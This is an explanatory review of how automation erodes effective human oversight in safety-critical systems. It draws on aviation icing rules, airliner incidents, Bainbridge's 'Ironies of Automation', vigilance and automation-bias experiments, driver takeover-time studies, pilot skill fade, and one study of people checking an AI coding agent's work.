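# Automation and the loss of effective human oversight in safety-critical systems

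## What does an attentive human operator contribute to safety?

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner, car, infusion pump or chemical plant, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Most such systems have an operator who runs or supervises the system while it works, such as a pilot, driver, nurse or control-room worker. Engineers have spent decades handing more of the operator's work to machines, and over the same period psychologists and safety engineers have asked whether a person who now mostly watches can still provide effective oversight. Effective oversight requires someone who can notice a fault, understand it and change the outcome in time, and a person assigned to watch may be unable to do any of these things.

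### What a pilot does about ice

Regulators certify airliners to fly in icing only within set limits on conditions such as temperature and cloud water content. Outside those limits, ice can form behind the strips of wing that the de-icing equipment clears, and the aircraft can become hard to control. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Airworthiness Directives; Empresa Brasileira de Aeronautica, S.A. (EMBRAER) Model EMB-120 Series Airplanes* (1996) requires pilots of one regional turboprop to look for ice in places where it does not normally collect, on top of the wing behind the protected strip, or unusually far back on the propeller's spinner. If they see any of these, they must immediately ask air traffic control for a new route or altitude so they can leave the icing conditions. They must also fly by hand, because the autopilot may mask changes in the feel of the controls that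 would warn them of trouble.

The FAA acknowledged that crews had only visual cues to tell them that they had left the certified conditions, and that aircraft encounter conditions outside the certified range in normal service. Its remedy was to add text to the flight manual, estimated at one hour's work and $60 per aircraft, and leave the rest to the pilot. The FAA's general rule for US airlines, *Operation in icing conditions*, also relies on human judgement. It prohibits anyone from continuing a flight into icing that, in the opinion of the pilot or dispatcher, might endanger the flight.

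In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the ice behind the protected strip. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safeguard is anything that keeps a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm when it does. The safeguards here include the de-icing equipment, the certified limits, and the pilot's glance at the wing. The pilot is an unusual safeguard because one person backs up so many of the others.

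Operators keep the system within its operational limits, the conditions its designers built it for, and they also detect faults. On Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, one of three units supplying flight data to an Airbus A330's computers began to send false values. Two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *In-flight upset*, 2011). The captain distrusted the fluctuating readings on his own display and flew by hand, using the first officer's display and the standby instruments. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) credit his decision to stay on manual control with a faster response to the next dive. The crew regained altitude within about 20 seconds each time, but the dives injured 119 people.

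Sometimes operators have to improvise. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and the plane lost all three hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew, with help from a company check pilot who was aboard as a passenger, found that they could steer a little by running the remaining engines at different power settings. They reached the airport at Sioux City, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. US investigators later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same thing in a simulator and concluded that no training could have prepared a crew for it.

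Driving clearly shows how an attentive operator applies the law and common sense. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who notices a large building fire a few blocks ahead and takes another street to avoid the fire engines. The car has no fault and is well within its limits, but the driver knows how a fire affects traffic. The same driver stops at a stop sign when the junction is empty, because the law requires it, and will depart from ordinary driving habits to let an ambulance through.

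### How much this is worth

Operators do not do these jobs reliably, as icing accidents show. In *A Review of Pilot Ability to Assess Inflight Icing Hazards*, Green examined 234 icing accidents and incidents for the Air Line Pilots Association. The crew knew about the ice in 122 of them, and in 48 of those 122 they had also switched on the ice protection. In another 15 the crew did not know about the ice, and in the remaining 97 it is unclear from the records whether they knew. Green's explanation is that ice can be fairly benign up to a point and then abruptly dangerous, and that this point depends on things nobody can judge by eye from the cockpit. An EMB-120, the model in the FAA directive, crashed at Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997, seven months after the directive took effect. Green thinks the crew's difficulty in judging thin ice may have played a significant part.

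Green's collection contains only flights that went wrong, so it cannot show what share of crews judged the ice correctly and left. Sarter and colleagues' study has the opposite bias, because they picked 14 accidents that ended better than anyone might have expected and deliberately excluded the crews' mistakes from the analysis. Their cases show what a good crew can do, but are weak evidence of how often crews do it.

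Holbrook and Null, at NASA, compared how often human error contributes to accidents with how often pilots manage malfunctions. Studies implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, while observers on normal flights found pilots managing an aircraft malfunction on 20% of them. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. On those figures, human error contributed to up to about 310 accidents, and pilots managed a malfunction on nearly 49 million flights. The comparison is a useful corrective to accident statistics, but it overstates the pilots' contribution, because most malfunctions would not have brought the aircraft down and a computer might have handled many of them. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a joint NASA and FAA simulator study, states at the outset that little or no quantitative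 data exist on how many accidents crews avert.

An operator's contribution also varies with circumstances. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) compared five emergencies, including Qantas 72 and the fatal crashes of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. Experienced crews made well-timed and effective decisions, and time pressure seemed to hurt performance. FAA staff chose the cases, and the researchers call their inferences somewhat speculative. Still, if an operator's usefulness depends on experience and time, automation's effect on both matters a great deal.

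### Degrees of automation

How much an operator can do depends on their place in the operation. A nurse who must confirm every dose before a pump gives it is approving each action. An airline crew with the autopilot on is supervising a stream of actions, which continues unless they step in. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no part in the operation at all. Inattention has different effects in these arrangements. If the nurse walks away, the pump waits. If the pilots stop paying attention, the aircraft flies on, rightly or wrongly. (A nurse who confirms doses without reading them has, in practice, moved closer to the pilots' position.)

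*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can automate some stages more than others. The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does.

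An insulin system for a person with diabetes can automate all four stages. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts the glucose level and picks a dose, and a pump delivers it. A simpler version shows the reading and the forecast but leaves the patient to choose the dose and press the button. Working out doses every day keeps these patients in practice. Patients with the full version mainly have to notice the rare occasion when the sensor or the software has gone wrong, and then remember how to manage without it. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design primarily by this kind of effect on the person, and secondarily by the machine's reliability.

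### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what happens to the human operator is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had mainly chemical plants and similar industries in mind. She begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to design the operator out. The designer automates whatever he or she knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job and that may come with little support. The two main tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

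People cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens, so designers add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The plant's owners also expect the operator to check an automatic controller that they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, so the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the owners bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

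An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" notes that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to build that picture. Someone who has only been watching has less of all three, when something has already gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

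A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings stay normal until it can correct no further. The FAA wants the autopilot off in severe ice for a similar reason. The US National Transportation Safety Board's alert to pilots, *Flying in Icing Conditions?*, likewise warns that continuous use of the autopilot can keep a pilot from feeling ice build up.

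Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, drawing on findings from other people's studies of attention and plant operators. The "impossible task" is probably the step most open to doubt. A supervisor can sometimes catch a machine's mistakes without repeating its calculation. For example, a pilot who sees ice on the wrong part of the wing does not need to know what the autopilot was computing. But this only helps when the effects of a bad decision are visible early and through some independent source. Bainbridge also favored automatic shutdown for plants where it is simple and cheap, and she thought that failures unfolding within seconds required a reliable automatic response. Her argument applies most strongly to processes that cannot simply be stopped, such as an aircraft's flight.

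### The argument in premises

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, take up the problem at the point where the operator disappears. Their subject is driverless cars, but their central claim is broader. The more people automate beyond a practical human ability to oversee, they argue, the more pressing the new safety issues become, and this will hold for many kinds of safety-critical system. They do not set the argument out formally. It comes to something like this:

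1. Safety has depended on an operator who notices faults, keeps the system within its limits, improvises, and applies law and common sense.
2. Automation weakens the operator's ability to do these things, or removes the operator.
3. Ordinary engineering practice does not automatically replace what the operator did.

If all of that is true, some of the safety work goes undone whenever automation outruns oversight, unless somebody deliberately assigns it elsewhere.

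Koopman and Widen argue that safety depends on the operator because drivers have always been responsible for handling situations that designers cannot fully list, respecting operational limits, cooperating with emergency services and other road users, and obeying legal and ethical constraints. A car with nobody at the wheel has clearly lost the operator's contribution. That loss has to be shown for systems that keep a human supervisor, and the case rests on Bainbridge's reasoning until experiments can support it. To support their claim about engineering practice, Koopman and Widen cite safety standards that carry assumptions from human-supervised driving, and incidents such as robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and obstructed emergency crews. Nearly all their evidence comes from roads. For medicine, they offer little more than the analogy that an autonomous device would have to guard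 against its own misuse wherever a clinician could not.

Even if all the premises are true, the automated system could still be safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year and its operators catch 99 in every 100, missing ten. If automation makes the operators less attentive and they catch only 90 in every 100, they would miss 100. The automation would then have to prevent nine in ten of the dangerous situations to bring the number missed back to ten. Some automation may well do that. The following sections examine each premise, and then whether automation prevents enough dangerous situations to make up for the additional ones operators miss.

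## Why do people stop noticing errors in automation that is usually right?

Bainbridge reasoned that someone who only watches a machine will watch it badly. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1940s and have found three ways it can come true. In the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. In automation complacency, people check a machine less once it has been reliable for a while. In automation bias, people use the machine's answer in place of their own check, so they follow its wrong advice or miss problems it did not report.

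A hypothetical control-room worker on a night shift misses a brief flicker because she has been watching a quiet display for two hours. She no longer walks over to read the pressure gauge, because the automatic monitor has been right for months. When the monitor displays an instruction to close a valve, she closes it, although a gauge in front of her shows normal pressure. A rest break would probably help her notice the flicker, but would do little to make her check the gauge or question the instruction.

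Researchers measure the vigilance decrement by comparing the share of signals people detect in successive periods of a watch, which requires no automation. They measure complacency by varying how reliable a machine has been and counting how many of its failures people catch. To measure automation bias, they give the same events to people with and without a machine's help and count two kinds of error: omissions, where the machine gave no warning and the person did nothing, and commissions, where the person followed a wrong recommendation from the machine.

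Policy writing often merges these concepts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, including reduced monitoring.

### Long watches and rare signals

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators seemed to get worse during a watch. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer jump around a blank clock face once a second for two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Neither distraction by another task nor trust in a machine can explain the decline, because the test involved neither.

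People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even if they have only just started watching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images of cluttered objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop each search sooner.

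Each improvement to an automated system makes its remaining failures rarer, so the person overseeing it can be expected to catch a smaller share of them. The total number missed can still fall. At those miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 tools if 500 were present, 16 if 100 were present, and 3 if 10 were present. A mature autopilot fails much less often than one time in a hundred, and it is unclear how much higher the miss rate would climb when failures are that rare.

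### How a steady record changes checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiment to show complacency in people's performance. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how many of those the people caught. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

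After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. People who did the monitoring with no other task caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So participants were able to see the failures, but they missed more of them when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability never changed.

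The comparison is better evidence about the effect of consistent reliability than of high reliability, because the constant group included people whose automated routine was constantly poor. The result is often summarised as "reliable automation makes people complacent", which slightly overstates it. In practice, consistent and high reliability usually occur together, since equipment in service does not get noticeably worse every ten minutes.

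A person with nothing else to do won't necessarily watch well either. Mackworth's subjects had only one task and still got worse at it. Their watch was four times as long as a session in the 1993 experiment, and the signal they were watching for, a double jump of a pointer, is easy to miss.

### Using the machine's answer

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work done with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka tested whether people with a decision aid miss more events than people without one. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong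 instruction on another six. Skitka told the students in advance that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. One of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

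The figure of 0.18 probably makes the unaided students look better than they were. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, and these students responded correctly to only about 82% of the 88 ordinary events. But even if they had missed the other 18%, the aided students' miss rate of 41% on the unannounced events would still be more than twice as high.

The aid nevertheless raised the overall score from 83.68 correct responses in 100 to 88.67. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid got about 83 right, and those without it got about 72. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves about 6 right with the aid and about 12 without it on the 12 events where it failed. Whether the higher total is a real improvement depends on what happens in those 12 cases, which may be the most important ones in an aircraft or a hospital.

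Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two accounts of automation bias that might explain why the students followed instructions that their own gauges contradicted. One is based on mental short cuts and the other on excessive trust. Skitka's results do not fit the simplest version of the trust account, because the students on average underestimated the aid. It was right about 94% of the time, and they afterwards put it at about 82%. Differences between students do fit the trust account, however. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, one of the strongest correlations Skitka reports. The questionnaires alone do not support a confident reading, since the students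 filled them in after making the errors.

### Experts and instructions

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine seems to be managing to those that still need manual control. If the machine then fails without a warning, the person is not watching it. If it gives wrong advice, the person gives too little attention to the information that would expose the mistake, so that information doesn't change the decision.

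On this account, there is no reason to expect expertise to protect people, since experts have other tasks too. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams too. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Training can reduce some errors even if it cannot prevent them. Skitka's second experiment used the same simulation with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, some learned that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students with only the basic training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, compared with 2.59 for those who had learned about the errors. Telling students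 that they must check made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. No form of training reduced omission errors.

That difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, whereas with an omission the screen shows nothing new and the person has to remember to look.

Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. The experiment was a fairly unfavourable test of teamwork, because the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the display, and only the pilot could press the buttons. But real co-pilots also have other work, so the test was not unrealistic.

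### Drivers in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. If people's attention drifts away from whatever a machine is handling, drivers' attention should drift from the road during this everyday task. Individual studies have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants. Nearly half of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The paper reports each difference between manual and partly automated driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

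The researchers expected automation to reduce mental workload, but on average it did not. The pooled difference was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. Some studies found lower workload with the automation on, and others found higher. Results also varied with the type of measurement. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload under automation, while questionnaires suggested less, though the questionnaire difference was not statistically significant. Reaction times are hard to interpret here, because a driver may respond slowly from having too much to do or too little.

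An earlier review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, found that average self-reported workload fell from 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving to 22.7% in highly automated driving. They defined a highly automated car as one that no longer needs constant watching, but they included any system that both steered and controlled speed. Vasta and Biondi attribute the difference between the reviews partly to this mix of systems and partly to the earlier review's reliance on questionnaires and simulators. Supervising a car may be about as much work as driving it, at least for people who take the supervising seriously.

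The evidence on where drivers look is firmer. With partial automation on, drivers looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated this estimate. But in one study that followed two groups of drivers for at least a year, only one group looked away more with the automation on.

Side tasks, such as using a phone, increased less, by 0.28, and most of that increase came from three simulator samples. The on-road studies alone showed no significant increase, and the tests for publication bias showed signs of it. The evidence that partial automation makes drivers pick up their phones is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them look away.

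Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising is boring, and that drivers look around to bring their mental activity back up to a comfortable level. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that workload did not fall, unless looking around kept it up, and the studies cannot show whether it did. A shift in gaze also doesn't show by itself that drivers miss hazards, because that depends on how long each glance lasts and what is happening on the road at the time.

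de Winter and colleagues found that attention freed by automation can go either way. Drivers whom experimenters had instructed or motivated to look for objects around them could notice more with automation than without it. Drivers who took up other tasks noticed less. Both results fit an explanation based on where people direct their attention, and they suggest that automation does not have one fixed effect on awareness.

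### An experiment with an AI coding agent

Most of this research used machines that monitor gauges or follow lanes. An AI agent that writes software poses a different problem for its overseer, because its finished work looks plausible whether or not it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people used such an agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it passed the check but contained a mistake, and the participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

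The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. When they missed a mistake and rated their confidence, 79% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

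The preceding task also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This looks like a smaller version of the 1993 result, with a single success enough to make people relax again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right given that the smaller group had only six participants.

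The experiment has other limits as evidence about automation. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the experiment did not test automation that is usually right. It also had no comparison group writing the code by hand, so some of the misses may reflect how hard it is to find subtle mistakes in anyone's code. Skill played a part, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

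### Is complacency a fault?

Calling an operator "complacent" blames them, often unfairly. Attention is limited, and it is sensible to give less of it to something that rarely goes wrong. Even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some failures. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who looked at it every 30 seconds would catch about a third of these events, and looking more often would mean neglecting the joystick. Calling that person complacent requires evidence that they looked less often than the risk justified, and a count of missed failures does not provide it.

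Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when the system had been doing well. Some skipped checks knowingly, while others realised they had done so only after something had gone wrong.

Two findings suggest that good management of attention does not explain all of these missed errors. If Skitka's students had been moving their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. And the programmers who missed mistakes were mostly confident that their code met the requirements, which would be surprising if they had knowingly accepted a risk to save time.

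Even a conscientious operator can struggle to judge how far to trust a machine. People learn this largely from their own experience of the machine, which gives them very little information about rare failures. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. One that fails on average once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance. An operator who has seen 1,000 good results in a row cannot tell with any confidence which machine they have, although one fails a hundred times as often. If a failure could kill someone, the two machines need very different amounts of checking.

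## Can someone who has only been watching take over?

When an operator notices that the machine has gone wrong, or an alarm makes it obvious, they suddenly have to fly the aircraft or drive the car themselves. Researchers describe this person as "out of the loop" and call the trouble that follows the out-of-the-loop problem.

A takeover, the passage of control from the machine to a person, can fail because the person lacks situation awareness or the skill to do the job by hand. Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings, what that state means, and what is likely to happen next. People can often rebuild it in seconds or minutes, if they have that long, but skill fades over months or years and nobody regains it during an emergency.

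### What happens after the alarm

A driver might be playing a game on a tablet while her car drives itself along a motorway. When the car approaches roadworks it cannot handle, it beeps and displays a takeover request. She has to notice the signal, look up, understand what the traffic is doing, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then stabilise the car at a sensible speed and distance from other vehicles. These steps overlap, and she may well have her hands on the wheel before she knows why the car is handing over control.

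Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed these steps in a simulator. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove on a German motorway at 120 km/h. Some drove by hand, some supervised an automated car, and others read or played Tetris while the car drove itself. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the Tetris players to complete each step, and how far a car travels in that time if it keeps its speed.

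| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

The slower drivers seem to have been in charge of the car for several seconds before they checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Automation accounts for only part of that delay, because people who had been driving all along also took some time to look at the mirror, though the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer. A first glance is only a rough sign of situation awareness, because people can look at a mirror without taking much in.

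Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic, partly because the wheel is always in the same place. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another, possibly because the movement is mostly a reflex. The time they need to understand the traffic depends on how much of it there is. One glance can show a driver that there is a lorry in the next lane, but she has to watch it for a while to judge whether it is gaining on her, and longer to guess whether it will pull out.

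Slow understanding did not always lead to bad driving. When Kuehn and colleagues' drivers had to brake immediately after the request to take over, those who had been using automation braked as promptly as the manual drivers and kept at least as much distance from the car in front. The strongly distracted ones drove a little slower afterwards, perhaps out of caution. Collisions and near misses were about as common in manual driving as after automation. But the handover conditions were lenient. The automation detected every situation it could not handle, stayed in control until the driver switched it off, and stopped the car if the driver had not responded within ten seconds, which happened with some drivers.

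### Watching and understanding

The classic experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem did not involve sudden alarms or distracted drivers. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task that an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, could do for them. Then the expert system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. (Other researchers have since pooled many experiments on the degree of automation to see how general the effect is.)

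Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people get, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out what each piece of information means for the choice, while someone reading a route the computer has chosen can follow every step without working that out. This differs from the failures of attention in the previous section because even a conscientious watcher can be passive. If Endsley and Kiris are right, telling operators to watch more carefully will only partly solve the problem.

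People can also take control promptly without regaining much awareness. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment in two driving simulators, with usable data from 87 people. They read, ate, drank, did puzzles or used a phone for two to four minutes while the car drove itself, and then received a takeover request. The researchers told them to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe.

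People with phones tended to take over quickly, which would rank them among the better performers on time alone, but they often carried on with the film or game as they began to drive. Hardly anyone, whatever they had been doing, used the mirrors to work out what was going on. Some people needed more than ten seconds, the limit in the rules for the first automated lane-keeping systems, in some cases because they put their things away first. They did not know about the limit, so they judged for themselves how long to take, and may have been faster if they had to hurry.

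### The spread of takeover times

Most experiments measure takeover time from the request, or from the event itself if there is no request, to the driver's first real action on the steering wheel or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

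Much of that range reflects how much time people had rather than how much they needed. At the short end, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign in less than a second. At the long end, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Across the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. In experiments that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one.

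Other differences are harder to explain as the driver's choice. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over, while watching or reading something hands-free added only 0.29. In a handful of studies, people who had had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than people who had stayed alert with nothing else to do. In a similarly small group of studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A motorist who has not had to take over in months is more like a participant doing so for the first time, but does not know to expect an emergency.

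Averages are little help in deciding how much warning a driver needs. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that some individuals could have been far slower than these means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The distribution has a long tail on the slow side. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about one driver in 20 would take more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.

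Eriksson and Stanton, at the University of Southampton, measured how long individual drivers needed to take control when there was no emergency. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, with and without a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked. At 70 mph, a car would travel about 60 metres during the shortest takeover and about 800 metres during the longest.

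Those 800 metres may do no harm if the automation is still driving properly, which requires the car to have detected its limit that far in advance. If the automation has stopped working, even 60 metres is a long way to travel with nobody in control. The same takeover time can therefore be safe or fatal depending on how early the system detects a problem, and it may not detect it at all.

Giving everyone half a minute has drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra time adds little safety, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose adapting the time allowed to the driver by adding a buffer to a predicted takeover time. This seems sensible for planned handovers, such as at the end of a stretch of motorway. But it requires the car to predict a particular person's response fairly well, and it can't help with a sudden failure.

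Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, much less than the average in the experiments. Those drivers were presumably watching for trouble, so we can infer little from their speed about what someone reading a newspaper would do.

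### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers of today's partly automated cars often take over without being asked, because they see something they do not like. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 such real-world takeovers, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. In 65.6% of the cases in which drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, so there was often no single moment at which the machine stopped driving and the person started.

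In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, or how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

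Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a car catching up with another keeps getting closer until braking has removed the difference in speed, so the figures don't show that human control made the situation worse. They do show that stabilising the car is a separate step from taking over, and that an experiment that stops timing when the driver first touches the brake will miss the most dangerous moment. Wang and Zhou's sample is favourable because it includes only drivers who intervened, which leaves out anyone who never noticed the problem.

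### Skills that fade and skills that never form

A driver who is fully aware of a skid may still not know how to steer out of it, either because she has forgotten or because she never learned. Holbrook and Null list atrophied skills and skills that crews never really learned as separate reasons why accidents continue. The two are easy to confuse after an accident, when all anyone can see is that the crew did the wrong thing, but a refresher course is meant for people who once had the skill.

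Different skills also fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand skills, which were scanning instruments and moving the controls. They had become significantly worse at thinking skills such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

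Airline pilots are a less clear case because they fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. With different amounts of automation switched off, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away instead of landing. A co-pilot carried out routine instructions but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

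The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the relevant automation off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot on, 15% when flying entirely by hand, and 23% when steering by hand with other aids on. None of these differences was statistically significant. They did have more trouble holding their speed in the busy missed approach, again mainly when some of the automation was still on.

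The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All 16 had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots had remembered how the equipment worked but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

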